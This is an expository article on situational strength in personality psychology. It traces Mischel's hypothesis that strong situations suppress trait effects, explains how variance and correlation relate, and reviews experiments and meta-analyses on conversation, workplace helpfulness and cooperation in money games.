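# Strong and weak situations: when traits govern behavior

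## What strong and weak situations are

Situational strength, a concept from personality and organizational psychology, is how clearly a situation signals which behavior is wanted and how strongly it presses people toward it. A driver approaching a red traffic light is in a strong situation. Every driver knows what the light means, and driving on can end in a fine or a collision, so bold and timid drivers alike stop. Funerals are also strong situations, and guests who are loud at dinner parties speak quietly at them. A free afternoon is a weak situation because no one has asked for anything in particular, many activities are possible, and little depends on the choice. One person phones friends and another spends the time alone working on a broken radio, and someone who knew them both might well have guessed which would do which.

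The standard claim is that traits predict behavior in weak situations and hardly at all in strong ones. A trait is a lasting tendency, such as extraversion, that psychologists can measure and compare across individuals. Meyer, Kelly and Bowling (2018) observe that psychologists often treat the claim as a truism, but Cooper and Withey (2009), in *The Strong Situation Hypothesis*, found that the evidence for it falls short.

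### Mischel's proposal

The idea gained ground after 1968, when the personality psychologist Walter Mischel criticized research on traits for neglecting the situations in which people act. His criticism fed a long dispute over whether personality or circumstance matters more. In 1977 Mischel asked the more useful question of when each has powerful effects, and answered that situations matter most when they are strong and personality matters most when situations are weak.

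*Dissecting Situational Strength* (Dalal, Meyer and colleagues, 2012) lists four things that Mischel thought a strong situation provides: conspicuous cues that everyone interprets alike, prescriptions for appropriate behavior, the training or information people need to behave that way, and adequate incentives to do so. The red light meets all four conditions: the lamp is hard to miss, the traffic code requires drivers to stop, driving lessons have taught them how to brake, and the risk of fines and collisions gives them an incentive. Training matters because people can know what to do and still behave differently if they lack the skill, as beginning violinists do when they play from the same score.

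Mischel's example of a weak situation was the Thematic Apperception Test, in which a psychologist shows someone an ambiguous picture and asks for a story about it. The story depends more on the storyteller than on the picture. *The Strong Situation Hypothesis* notes that at a traffic light, which is a strong situation, the color of the light predicts drivers' behavior better than their personalities do.

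On this account, personality guides behavior in weak situations because people need some guide to action. When they cannot tell from their surroundings what is appropriate, they rely on their own inclinations, the most obvious guide they have left. Mark Snyder and William Ickes, who restated the idea in a 1985 handbook chapter, wrote that in a strong situation people's attention shifts from their own tendencies to the information around them. The usual modern definition, which follows their chapter, is that situational strength consists of implicit or explicit external cues about how desirable a possible behavior is. Snyder and Ickes considered situational strength the most important single feature of a situation.

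Situational strength is a matter of degree. Dalal and colleagues contrast a red light with a yellow one, where norms conflict and the right action is less well defined. At a yellow light, daring drivers tend to accelerate and cautious ones tend to brake.

### Clarity, consistency, constraints and consequences

For decades, researchers who wrote about situational strength had no agreed way to measure it, so they used stand-ins. The most common was autonomy, meaning workers' freedom to decide what to do and how to do it. Others used office politics, reasoning that intrigue makes it less clear what conduct is proper, and still others used feedback. For example, Jeffrey LePine and colleagues found that mostly male teams made very aggressive decisions when they received no feedback on their task, but not when they received it. The result fits the theory if feedback strengthens a situation. But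 a study of autonomy and a study of feedback can have little in common even when both are described as studies of situational strength.

In *A Review and synthesis of situational strength in the organizational sciences* (2010), Meyer, Dalal and Hermida sorted the existing measures into four facets. They were writing about jobs, but the facets also apply to other situations.

**Clarity** is the extent to which cues about what a person should do are available and easy to understand. A warehouse worker has more clarity with a step-by-step packing sheet than with only a manager's instruction to "help out where needed."

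**Consistency** is the extent to which those cues agree. A nurse may receive a clear instruction from one doctor to wake a patient and a clear instruction from another to let the patient sleep. Neither action has both doctors' support, so the nurse's choice depends more on temperament.

**Constraints** are outside limits on a person's freedom to decide and act. They can come from supervisors, enforced rules, monitoring and social pressure. A cashier who works under a camera, with a till that opens only for a recorded sale, has few options.

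**Consequences** are the important effects that decisions have on anyone concerned. Dalal and colleagues compare explosives handlers with tour guides. Nearly all explosives handlers work carefully because carelessness can kill, while the tour guides who work carefully are mainly those who are careful by nature.

The four facets suppress personality in different ways. When clarity and consistency are high, people know what is expected and need not consult their own inclinations. Constraints and consequences leave those inclinations in place but make them difficult or risky to act on. As Dalal and colleagues point out, a situation can therefore be strong on one facet and weak on another. For example, a bank clerk alone with an open safe knows precisely what the rules require, but if no one will count the money, constraints are weak and the clerk's behavior depends a good deal on personality.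 For predicting behavior, Dalal and colleagues recommend a global measure that combines all four facets.

Consequences is the least tidy facet because it covers both harm or benefit to other people and reward or punishment for the person who acts. Mischel's condition about incentives concerned only reward and punishment. The two kinds of consequence often occur together. A careless explosives handler, for example, is likely to be among the injured. But an absolute ruler's decision to go to war affects millions of people and may do the ruler no harm. That situation is very strong if judged by its effects on others, but weak if judged by the ruler's own risk. Effects on others restrain only someone who cares about those others, and caring about them is itself a disposition. This is a good reason to keep Mischel's narrower condition in mind when asking whether outside pressure overrides personality.

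### Average, variance and correlation

Accounts of strong situations tend to conflate three claims. The first is that people in strong situations do more of what is wanted, on average. The second is that their behavior varies less from person to person, so its variance is smaller. Variance measures how widely individuals spread around the average, and is the square of the standard deviation. The third is that the correlation between trait and behavior is lower. Ignoring its sign, this correlation runs from 0, when a trait score does not help predict what individuals do, to 1, when it predicts their behavior perfectly.

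A situation can shift average behavior without reducing the variance. A bonus for punctuality, for example, might bring every employee in ten minutes earlier and leave the differences between them unchanged. But when a behavior is something a person either does or does not do, the average determines the variance. If a share *p* of people act in a certain way, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Pressure that raises the share from 50 to 98 percent cuts the variance from 0.25 to about 0.02, while pressure that raises it from 2 to 50 percent increases the variance more than twelvefold. Strong pressure toward an unusual act can therefore make people differ more than before, because some give in and others hold out.

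Rating scales cause a related problem. Rohrer and Arslan (2021) show with simulated data that when many scores bunch up at the top of a scale, the scale hides differences between the people there. An ordinary regression comparing two groups then shows a flatter relation between trait and behavior in the group nearer the ceiling, even though the underlying relation is the same in both. A strong situation that moves everyone toward the top of a five-point scale could produce this pattern without suppressing any trait.

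Lower variance in behavior does not imply a weaker correlation between traits and behavior, but Mischel's argument depends mostly on that inference. Shared expectations make people behave alike, which seems to leave traits little to predict.

Suppose behavior is the sum of two independent parts. One comes from the trait and has a standard deviation of 1. The other comes from everything else, including mood, chance, other traits and measurement error, and has a standard deviation of 2. Variances of independent parts add, so the total variance is 1² + 2² = 5. The correlation *r* between trait and behavior is the standard deviation of the trait's part divided by the total standard deviation, or 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. A strong situation might halve either part, or both.

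| What the strong situation halves | Trait's part (SD) | Everything else (SD) | Total variance | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the weak situation) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.45 |
| The trait's part only | 0.5 | 2 | 4.25 | 0.24 |
| Both parts | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.45 |
| Everything else only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.71 |

Variance falls in all three strong situations, but the correlation falls in one, stays the same in another and rises in the third. The largest drop in variance, to a quarter of its former size, leaves the correlation unchanged, while the smallest, only 15 percent, accompanies a weaker correlation. A situation lowers the correlation only if it reduces the trait's contribution to the variance by a larger proportion than it reduces the rest. Some situations do the opposite. An examination hall, for example, has clear instructions, strict rules and real stakes, and its purpose is to remove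 noise so that differences in ability show.

Rohrer and Arslan write the same relation in a general form:

*r* = *b*σ<sub>x</sub> / √(*b*²σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>e</sub>²)

Here *b* is the slope, or how much behavior changes for each unit of the trait; σ<sub>x</sub> is the spread of the trait among the people studied; and σ<sub>e</sub> is the spread in behavior that the trait does not explain.

Researchers can reach different conclusions depending on whether they compare slopes or correlations. If a situation halves both the part of behavior that a trait explains and the part it doesn't, the slope halves because the trait makes half as much difference to what people do, but the correlation stays the same. If only the unexplained part halves, the correlation rises even though the trait makes as much difference as before. Rohrer and Arslan give an example from a study by Tanja Gerlach and colleagues,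 who asked single people twice what they wanted in a partner. By the second survey, many had found one. The slope from earlier to later preferences was very similar in the two groups, but the correlation was higher among those still single. The others had adjusted their preferences to their new partner, which scattered their answers more widely around the line.

The correlation also depends on the spread of the trait. Suppose the people who apply for a job and are hired fall within a narrow range of conscientiousness, so that σ<sub>x</sub> is half as large as in the general population. With the numbers used above, the correlation drops to 0.24 and the total variance to 4.25, the same values as if the job had halved the trait's effect, even though the trait still affects each worker as much as ever. People outside the laboratory rarely enter situations at random, so a low correlation in a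 strictly controlled occupation may reflect who works there as much as how the controls affect them.

### The restricted variance interaction

*Situation Strength as a Basis for Interactions in Psychological Models* (Cortina, Köhler and colleagues, 2022) extends Mischel's reasoning well beyond personality. The paper is about interactions, in which the effect of one thing on another depends on a third. For example, a drug may help most patients but harm those who take a certain other drug. Psychologists often predict interactions but often struggle to explain why a particular one should occur.

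In a restricted variance interaction, a change in a third variable makes some values of another variable less plausible, so that variable varies less and its relations with other variables change. *Restricted Variance Interaction Effects* (2019) set out this form of the argument earlier for management research. For example, if every shop in a town closes at six, nobody buys groceries at ten in the evening, so a preference for shopping late cannot show in when people shop, as it could if the shops were open all night. Mischel's strong situation is an interaction of this kind, with social expectations in place of the closing time and a trait in place of the preference.

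Arguing this way is more precise because a researcher has to name the values that disappear and the variable whose spread shrinks. Cortina and colleagues maintain that researchers can then work out the direction of an interaction, and sometimes even its size, and that doing so shows some traditional arguments to be mistaken. As the table above shows, "behavior varies less" is compatible with a lower, an equal or a higher correlation, depending on which part of the variation in behavior has shrunk.

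The argument can also be checked directly by testing whether behavior varies less in strong situations. *Situational Strength Interactions* (Keeler, Kong and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 132 articles whose reasoning implied such a difference, though only a handful had explicitly connected their hypotheses to variance. In the 100 articles that allowed a comparison, variance mostly differed little between weak and strong situations. Where it did differ, it was often greater in the strong situation.

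Traits may still predict less in strong situations, because a situation that reduces only the variance due to a trait barely changes the total variance. But this finding counts against the usual explanation, that everyone ends up behaving alike. Larger variance in strong situations is even harder to reconcile with that explanation. The pattern is not universal, though. In a meta-analysis of cooperation in economic games, Li found the smaller variance that Mischel's account predicts (*Unlocking Personality*, doctoral dissertation, 2025).

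### Trait activation and affordances

A situation can leave people free to act as they like and still reveal nothing about a given trait. Someone spending a free afternoon alone in a mountain hut is in a very weak situation, but an observer would learn almost nothing about that person's honesty, because there is nobody to deceive and nothing to steal. The observer would also learn little about the person's sociability, because there is nobody to talk to.

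Trait activation theory, which Robert Tett developed with Hal Guterman and later with Dawn Burnett, holds that people express a trait in response to cues relevant to that trait. Psychologists call the opportunity a situation gives people to express a particular trait an affordance. For example, a chance to cheat is an affordance for dishonesty, and a room full of strangers is one for extraversion. Affordance is different from strength, which is how much pressure there is toward some behavior. Tett and Burnett compared a situation's relevance to the station on a radio and its strength to the volume.

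Tett and Guterman tested the idea in 2000. Participants took a personality test covering five traits, including risk taking, empathy and sociability, and then reported what they would do in imagined scenarios, each written to engage one of the traits. Overall, scores predicted intentions best when the scenario matched the trait. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than actual behavior, but the study shows that a trait's predictive power can change with the situation even when there is no pressure to give a particular answer.

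The two ideas are easiest to tell apart when one of them stays fixed. For example, the colleagues in two groups could all use one another's help, so both groups give people a chance to show agreeableness. In the first group, everyone expects members to help each other, and even disagreeable people do. In the second, the members haven't yet settled how they will work together. A newcomer who sees that some advice would save a colleague an afternoon may offer it or keep quiet, and agreeable newcomers are more likely to offer it.

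In practice, strength and affordance often change together. A large cash prize for a false report raises the consequences of the choice, which should make the situation stronger, but it also makes dishonesty more tempting. Li concludes from work on paid dishonesty that strong situations with high affordances may amplify individual differences instead of restricting them. Li also leaves consistency out of the definition of strength, keeping only clarity, consequences and constraints, so the definition is still not settled.

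Affordance makes the theory more realistic but also easier to defend against contrary evidence. If honesty scores fail to predict behavior in a weak situation, a defender can always reply that the situation offered no real chance to be dishonest. This reply is credible only if the defender identified the trait and the lack of opportunity before seeing the results.

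## Talkative people in free and scripted conversations

Conversation is a convenient place to test the theory. Few people doubt that extraverts talk more than introverts, an observer can easily record who speaks, and a researcher can enlist the other people in the room to make silence awkward or talk unwelcome.

In 1982 the psychologists Monson, Hesley and Chernick ran such a test. The master's thesis *Impact of Situational Factors on Attention to Detail* (Hoepner, 2018) describes the procedure. Participants first filled in a questionnaire about how introverted or extraverted they were. In the weak situation, each participant spent seven minutes alone in a room with an intercom and could talk into it or ignore it, with no indication of what they ought to do. In the strong situation, each participant sat with two people who were working with the researchers. These confederates gently encouraged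 conversation in one version and discouraged it in the other.

Extraverts were more likely than introverts to talk when alone with the intercom. The two groups behaved more alike with the confederates, as Mischel's theory predicts. Hoepner gives the direction of the difference but not the correlation in each condition or the number of participants, so her account doesn't show whether extraversion stopped mattering under pressure or only mattered less.

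It was sensible for the confederates to encourage talk as well as discourage it. If they had only discouraged it, extraverts might have talked little because they had no chance to be sociable, which is a lack of affordance and not an effect of strength. Encouragement gives extraverts every chance, so if introverts then talk nearly as much as extraverts do, pressure is the more likely explanation.

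The comparison with the intercom is less clean because talking to an unseen listener differs from chatting with two people in more than the amount of pressure. Extraversion might predict one better than the other even without any encouragement or discouragement. Comparing with a room where the same two confederates are present but neither encourage nor discourage the participant isolates the effect of pressure.

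In a second study, Monson and colleagues asked participants how likely they would be to act in an introverted or extraverted way in imagined scenarios. Some scenarios added pressure through money or a grade. According to Hoepner, participants rated extraverted behavior as most likely where there was pressure to be extraverted and least likely where there was no pressure. This result concerns average behavior, so it doesn't show whether the incentives weakened the link between behavior and personality.

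The second study also tested whether extraversion predicts several acts taken together better than it predicts one. There is good statistical reason to expect this, because whether someone talks during one seven-minute wait depends on mood, tiredness and much else, and these influences average out over many occasions. If a trait correlates 0.2 with each of 20 acts, and the acts correlate 0.1 with one another, the trait correlates about 0.53 with the average of all 20. William Fleeson's *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) describes the same contrast in behavior generally, with traits predicting what people do at a given moment rather poorly but how they typically act over long periods very well. One short observation in a strong situation can therefore understate how much a disposition would show over years in the same situation.

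Even a well-designed experiment gives only a rough answer if it is small. Suppose that 30 people take part in each condition and that extraversion correlates 0.5 with talking in the weak situation and 0.1 in the strong one. If half the people in each condition count as extraverts and half as talkative, 75 percent of the extraverts are talkative in the weak situation and 55 percent in the strong one. Although the difference between the correlations looks large, with samples this small it isn't statistically significant by the usual standard, and the 95 percent confidence interval around the correlation of 0.5 runs from 0.17 to 0.73. Such an experiment can make the theory more plausible, but it can't measure how much a given amount of pressure reduces a trait's influence, and a result about talkativeness may not apply to honesty or ambition.

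### Helpfulness in the laboratory and at work

Beaty, Cleveland and Murphy (2001), in *The Relation between Personality and Contextual Performance in "Strong" Versus "Weak" Situations*, applied the question to contextual performance, which is work that supports colleagues and the organization without belonging to the core task, such as helping a new colleague or volunteering for an unpopular shift. Employees usually have some choice about this work, so personality can influence whether they do it. Beaty and colleagues expected personality to matter most when cues about the desired behavior were weak.

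Hoepner describes a laboratory experiment in which participants were divided among four conditions. The instructions stressed the importance of either contextual performance or the core task, or did not mention it. Participants then rated how likely they would be to do various helpful things and filled in a personality questionnaire. Neuroticism, extraversion and agreeableness correlated more strongly with both kinds of performance when the cues were weak than when they were strong.

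In the workplace study, employees filled in a personality questionnaire and reported how important each kind of work was to their managers. The researchers combined both kinds of work into one measure of job performance. Personality explained less of the variation in performance in strong situations than in weak ones.

Hoepner counts both studies as support for the prediction. Beaty and colleagues summarize their results more cautiously, reporting that the correlations "varied across situations with different expectations for performance," without specifying the direction. The two studies are reasonable evidence that expectations changed how well personality predicted helpfulness, probably in the predicted direction. Hoepner gives no figures for either difference, so we can't tell from that account how large the change was.

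The laboratory participants only reported what they would do. Instructions that stress helpfulness may also push most answers to the top of the rating scale, creating the ceiling problem that Rohrer and Arslan described. In the workplace study, employees judged what their managers expected. An agreeable employee may hear a firm expectation where a colleague hears a suggestion, so this measure of the situation is partly a measure of personality. Employees were also not randomly assigned to managers. Because the two studies have different weaknesses, they are more convincing together than either would be alone, provided that their results are as Hoepner reports.

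### Conventional wisdom and its evidence

In their 2009 review, *The Strong Situation Hypothesis*, Cooper and Withey trace the claim that strong situations dampen personality to an argument Mischel made in 1977. By 2009 the claim was conventional wisdom in personality psychology, social psychology and research on organizations. Cooper and Withey examined the evidence and found that researchers had claimed more than they had shown.

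One reason for the gap is the shortage of experiments. Cooper and Withey found only a handful of studies that directly manipulated situational strength, and so did Hoepner, who searched the literature again nine years later. Many of the other studies Hoepner found were surveys or used situational judgment tests. Surveys of workers can't easily separate the effect of a job from the effect of who takes it. Situational judgment tests ask people how they would respond to a described problem, so they record what people think they would do rather than what they actually do.

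The few experiments also used very different situations as strong ones. In 1973 Mischel, Ebbesen and Zeiss gave participants a test and told them they had succeeded or failed, while a control group read the instructions but took no test. They then observed how much attention people paid to favorable and unfavorable feedback. Those who believed they had succeeded, and that no more tests were coming, attended mostly to the favorable feedback, and personality predicted their attention only weakly. It predicted more after failure and in the control group. The pattern fits the theory, but succeeding on a test doesn't make it clear which feedback to read, so it is hard to justify calling that condition strong except by the uniform behavior that followed.

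An experiment that Withey himself published with Gellatly and Annett in 2005 has a related difficulty. Participants read about a dissatisfying workplace and rated how likely they were to try to solve the problem instead of giving up. Emotional stability made little difference when the instructions signaled how to respond, but in the version meant to be weak, emotionally stable participants were more willing to make an effort. However, the weak version also suggested that change was almost impossible and hardly worth the time, which is a fairly clear cue to give up. The emotionally stable participants may have differed from the rest in how they responded to discouragement, rather than in what they did when left to decide for themselves.

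People kept repeating the claim after the review. The psychology textbook chapter *The Social–Cognitive Approach* cites Cooper and Withey to support the statement that some situations lead almost everyone to behave similarly regardless of personality. Its example is a funeral, where almost everyone looks somber. That may well be true, but mourners can still differ in what they do, such as whether they speak to the widow or leave early.

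### Replies to the review

Cooper and Withey did not conclude from the shortage of tests that the theory was false. According to Dominic Prime's 2016 dissertation, also titled *The Strong Situation Hypothesis*, they thought the idea was promising and probably had some real basis.

Dalal and colleagues link the poor state of the evidence to the lack of an agreed measure of situational strength. Researchers often assumed that one job or scenario was stronger than another without measuring either. Such a study can fail because the theory is wrong or because the "strong" situation was weak, and researchers can't tell which from the result alone.

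Dalal and colleagues therefore built a questionnaire to measure situational strength at work. They wrote 77 statements about jobs and asked 101 students, all of whom worked at least part-time, to sort them into the four facets of strength. They favored statements that most students placed in the intended facet. Across two projects with more than 1,600 participants, statistical analysis supported the scale's four-facet structure. Strength also changed how conscientiousness and agreeableness related to voluntary help and deliberate harm at work. Hoepner reports that in the journal version, which Meyer and colleagues published in 2014, these traits predicted conduct better in weak situations than in strong ones. Two meta-analyses of job performance, summarized in *Situational Strength Cues from Social Sources at Work*, had similar results. The questionnaire improves on guessing strength from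 a job title, but it still measures the situation as workers perceive it, because they rate their own jobs.

Defenders can also point out that tests of interactions need large samples. A researcher has to estimate a trait's effect in each situation and compare the estimates, and the errors in both add to the uncertainty of the comparison. An experiment needs about 80 people in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between true correlations of 0.5 and 0.1, and about 360 in each if the true correlations are 0.3 and 0.1. Many small experiments would miss a real difference of that size.

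This reply defends the theory against small studies that find nothing, but it also weakens the evidence from small studies that support it. When estimates are noisy, only those that happen to be large reach statistical significance. If journals prefer significant results, the published differences will tend to be larger than the true ones.

Hoepner's own experiment shows how confusing the results from a small sample can be. Her 48 participants, nearly all of them undergraduates, tried to remember a list of words and the details of a company memo. In the strong condition, the instructions warned them that their extra course credit might depend on the word task and, for the memo, told them to imagine being a single parent whose job was at risk. In a pilot study, people given the strong instructions for the word task rated the consequences as clearly more severe than people given the plain ones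 did (averages of 3.00 and 1.58). The difference was much smaller for the memo (3.08 and 2.78).

The only significant interaction nevertheless appeared on the memo, where the manipulation had barely registered in the pilot. It also went against the theory, because less conscientious students did better when there were no consequences. Despite random assignment, students in the strong condition scored higher on conscientiousness (the correlation between condition and trait was 0.37). Chance could explain this in such a small group, but the students answered the personality questionnaire after the tasks, so the high-stakes instructions may also have changed how they described themselves. Hoepner warns that the sample is too small for general conclusions.

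Some later tests are harder for defenders to dismiss. Prime tested whether the social environment changed the link between personality and behavior toward others. He measured the environment in two ways, by people's ratings of it and by the group's average behavior. He found no evidence that either changed the link, and traits predicted behavior in all his models. Sun's *Are personality traits contextualized?* (2019) reports one study with imagined situations, one in a laboratory and two that followed people through their everyday lives. People acted more extraverted when the situation was rewarding, but trait extraversion predicted behavior in every context, and the strength of that relationship varied little. Sun compared rewarding and threatening situations with others, which is closer to affordance than to strength, so her findings do not refute Mischel. They do suggest that ordinary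 changes of circumstance leave the influence of traits largely intact, and that it may take considerable pressure to reduce that influence.

### What a good test needs

A researcher has to establish how strong a situation is without looking at the behavior the theory is meant to explain. *Proposal of a Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation (NIPS) model* notes that strong situations can be defined as those that restrict individual differences in behavior. That definition makes the restricted variance claim circular, so no experiment can count against it. It is better to describe the room to people who take no part in the experiment and ask them what someone in it ought to do and what would happen to a person who did otherwise. If they agree on what the person ought to do and expect serious consequences for doing otherwise, the situation is strong, however participants behave.

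The same paper compares situations to exam questions. A question that nearly everyone or almost no one answers correctly reveals little about who knows more. Marshall and Brown applied this reasoning to aggression. Hardly anyone is aggressive when provocation is very low, and many people are when it is high, so an aggressive temperament should show mainly when provocation is moderate. They treat both extremes as strong situations. But when there is no provocation, people are peaceful because they have nothing to be angry about, and nothing pressures them to behave that way. A definition based on uniform behavior cannot distinguish this from peace under threat of punishment.

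The exam comparison also shows how a trait can seem to lose its influence while the underlying inclination stays the same. Suppose that one in three introverts and two in three extraverts talk when left alone. The odds of talking are the share who talk divided by the share who don't, so they are four times as high for extraverts. Now suppose that strong encouragement multiplies everyone's odds by 20. About 91 percent of introverts and 98 percent of extraverts then talk. The odds are still four times as high for extraverts, but the gap between the percentages has shrunk from 33 points to 7. Knowing who is extraverted now helps little in predicting who will talk, but the original gap would return as soon as the encouragement stopped.

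The trait must be relevant to the behavior, and people need an equal opportunity to express it in both situations. Researchers should name the trait in advance and measure it before the manipulation, which could otherwise affect people's answers. They should also record the same behavior in both situations, preferably on several occasions.

Finally, the experiment needs enough participants, which can mean several hundred in each condition for differences of realistic size. That is hard to manage when two confederates must sit with every participant. Pooling many experiments that use similar tasks is more practical, and Li's 2025 meta-analysis did this with games played for money.

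## Cooperation and cheating in games played for money

For about sixty years, researchers have studied personality by watching people play simple games, often for real money. Games are better than offices for testing Mischel's claim because players' choices can cost them money, different laboratories record those choices similarly, and an experimenter can change one rule while keeping the others fixed.

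Many of the games are social dilemmas, in which each player earns more by acting selfishly but the players earn more together if they cooperate. Suppose two strangers who cannot talk to each other receive $5 each. Each can keep the money or give it to the other, and the experimenter doubles every gift. A player's earnings then depend on both choices:

| | The other gives | The other keeps |
|---|---|---|
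| The player gives | $10 | $0 |
| The player keeps | $15 | $5 |

Keeping earns a player $5 more whatever the other does, yet two players who both keep earn half of what they would have earned if both had given. Here giving is cooperation and keeping is defection. Pletzer (2018) explains that in every social dilemma, a player does best by defecting alone, second best when both cooperate, third best when both defect, and worst by cooperating alone. Game theorists call the two-player version the Prisoner's Dilemma.

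Nobody tells these players what to do or punishes them for keeping the money, so the situation is weak. An experimenter could strengthen it by fining players $8 for keeping the money. Giving would then pay $3 more than keeping, whatever the other player did, so both greedy and generous players would have a good reason to give.

A smaller fine could make players' choices differ more than they would with no fine. Suppose a player values each dollar the other receives at some fraction *a* of a dollar of her own. Giving costs her $5 and brings the other player $10, so she gives only if *a* is above 0.5. A $4 fine for keeping the money cuts the net cost of giving to $1 and lowers the threshold to 0.1. If *a* lies between 0 and 0.3 for most people, hardly anyone gives without a fine, some give under the $4 fine, and nearly everyone gives under the $8 fine. Each player's *a* is the same in all three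 games, but differences in *a* show in players' choices only when the threshold falls within the range of their values.

### Variance in strong and weak games

*Revisiting situational strength* (Li, Balliet and colleagues, 2025) pooled experiments on social dilemmas to test whether people behave more alike in strong situations. The meta-analysis is also a chapter of Li's dissertation, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

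Li and colleagues preregistered their analysis of 301 results and 25,670 participants, meaning they recorded their plans beforehand. They used theory to decide which situations were strong, looking for greater consequences, tighter constraints and more clarity. They then used ratings to confirm that people perceived those situations as stronger. In the example above, the fine adds consequences. A cap on how much a player may keep would add a constraint, and a plain request to give would add clarity.

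Cooperation varied less in the strong situations than in the weak ones. In a second test, Li and colleagues used people's ratings of how strong 138 experimental conditions from 41 studies seemed. Players' behavior varied less in the conditions with higher ratings. This test is not circular, because the ratings measure strength separately from the players' behavior. It can also detect degrees of strength that a division into strong and weak would miss, although conditions that differ in perceived strength may also differ in other ways, such as the number of players.

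This result contrasts with the earlier review by Keeler and colleagues, who found that variance differed little between strong and weak situations and was often higher in strong ones. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues compared a single kind of behavior and checked which situations were strong. Explicit rules about money may also constrain people more than many of the situations in the earlier review did. Either way, the games support the restricted variance claim better than earlier evidence did, at least for cooperation.

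Comparing a game with a job requires a measure of situational strength that applies to both. Dalal and colleagues' questionnaire covers only work, so *Development of the Generic Situational Strength (GSS) scale* (Li, Thielmann and colleagues, 2023) introduced a 24-item questionnaire for situations of any kind. It measures consequences, constraints and a third dimension that combines clarity with consistency. Combining the two makes sense because people who receive contradictory orders do not know what to do, even if each order is clear. The combination may also explain why Li's definition of strength has three parts, while Meyer, Dalal and Hermida's had four.

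### When most players make the same choice

When players can only cooperate or defect, the share who cooperate determines the variance in their choices, so the variance can fall just because the average changed.

Rules that make a game a stronger situation tend to change the average level of cooperation. *Institutions and cooperation*, a meta-analysis of structural features in social dilemmas, drew on 2,340 results from 229,528 participants and on 909 results from experiments that manipulated those features. Sanctions and communication raised cooperation the most. Sanctions attach consequences to a choice, and communication can make clear what the other players expect, so both plausibly make the situation stronger.

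In one sense this is no problem for Mischel, because if nearly everyone cooperates, people are behaving alike, as he said they would in a strong situation. But the drop in variance then adds no information beyond the change in the average. A larger drop than the change in the average alone would produce would be more informative.

Games with graded choices allow such a test. In a Public Goods Game, each member of a group decides how much to put into a common pot, and the experimenter multiplies the total and divides it equally among the members. If each player can contribute anything from $0 to $10 and the average contribution is *m*, the variance of the contributions can be at most *m*(10 − *m*). It reaches that maximum only when every player contributes either everything or nothing.

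Suppose contributions in a weak version average $5 with a standard deviation of $3. The variance is 9, which is 36 percent of 25, the maximum possible with that average. In a strong version, contributions average $9 with a standard deviation of $1.80. The variance is almost two-thirds lower, at 3.24, but it is still 36 percent of the maximum, which has fallen to 9. If the standard deviation in the strong version were only $0.90, the variance would be 9 percent of the maximum, and the higher average could not explain the whole drop in variance.

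Comparing games with the same average contribution is even better. An experimenter might ask every player to contribute exactly $5 and fine those who contribute any other amount. If contributions averaged $5 both before and after the fine was introduced, but ranged from $0 to $10 before and from $4 to $6 after, a change in the average could not explain the narrower range.

Mischel's prediction about uniform behavior therefore holds in the pooled result for social dilemmas. An additional pull toward a common choice would show only if variation in behavior fell by more than the averages require.

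Lower variance also does not establish that the link between traits and behavior is weaker, because a strong situation may remove chance variation along with the effects of personality, or instead of them. The economist Dimant reports an experiment on cooperation that examined both variance and traits. Participants faced different descriptive norms, which are patterns in what other people actually do. Under a tight norm, other people behave much alike. Under a loose norm their behavior varies widely, and under a polarized norm it clusters at the extremes.

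Behavior varied more under loose norms than under tight ones, and personal traits and values mattered more under loose and polarized norms than under tight ones. Both results support Mischel, since a tight norm gives people a clear and consistent cue. Under polarized norms, most participants chose extreme actions even though intermediate ones would have been less risky. Information about other people can therefore divide a group as well as unite it, depending on its content.

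### Which traits show in which games

If personality matters more in some games than in others, situational strength is only one possible reason. Another is that the rules determine which traits a player can express.

*Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) provides the largest body of evidence on this. It combines 770 studies reporting 3,523 effects of personality on prosocial behavior, or actions that benefit others and often leave the person who acts worse off. Between them, the studies used six games and measured 8 broad traits and 43 narrower ones, such as empathy and willingness to take risks.

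| Game | What players decide | Everyday counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator Game | One player divides money with another, who has no say | Donating to a charity |
| Ultimatum Game | One player offers a split; if the other rejects it, both get nothing | A take-it-or-leave-it salary offer |
| Trust Game | One player sends money, which grows on the way; the other returns as much or as little as she likes | Hiring a babysitter |
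| Prisoner's Dilemma | Two players independently cooperate or defect | Doping in elite sport |
| Public Goods Game | Group members contribute to a pot that grows and is shared equally | Housework in a shared flat |
| Commons Dilemma | Group members take from a shared resource that partly regrows | Fishing |

Thielmann and colleagues identified four broad affordances in such situations. One is the possibility of exploiting others. *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior*, a later test of the same framework, gives the example of a self-serve coffee shop where nobody checks whether customers pay, so a customer can take a free coffee at the expense of everyone who would miss the shop if it closed. The other three are the possibility of reciprocating someone's actions, a conflict between short-term and long-term interests, and dependence on others whose behavior is uncertain.

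The Dictator Game gives the dictator an almost pure opportunity for exploitation, because the recipient cannot respond. A greedy dictator has no reason to hide his greed, so anything a dictator gives suggests some concern for the recipient or for fairness. In the Ultimatum Game, a greedy player may offer half because he fears that a rejection will leave him with nothing. An equal split is therefore weaker evidence of generosity in the Ultimatum Game than in the Dictator Game.

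In a Trust Game, the first player decides how much money to send before knowing how much will come back, so her choice should depend on how trusting she is. The second player already knows what the first has done and can no longer be exploited by her, so his choice should depend little on his trust in others and a great deal on his willingness to exploit someone or repay a favor. In a Commons Dilemma, players who take too much now leave less for later rounds, so impatience can affect how much they take.

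Thielmann and colleagues derived predictions of this kind from the structure of the games rather than explaining each result after seeing it. Most traits significantly related to prosocial behavior were conceptually linked to the games' affordances, especially the possibility of exploitation. For several traits, though not all, the correlations within particular games also followed the predicted pattern. Affordances still explain why a trait can predict behavior in one game and barely predict it in another, even when neither game puts much pressure on players.

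The link between trust and cooperation also depends on the situation. In *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation*, a meta-analysis of 212 effect sizes, Balliet and Van Lange found that trust was more closely related to cooperation when players' interests conflicted more. This makes sense because trust matters little when the other player has nothing to gain from betrayal. Even a suspicious player can expect decent treatment if defecting against a cooperator earns 50 cents extra, but if it earns $50 extra, her decision depends much more on what she thinks of other people. The effect sizes covered both trust as a lasting trait and trust felt in the moment, so the result is not purely about personality.

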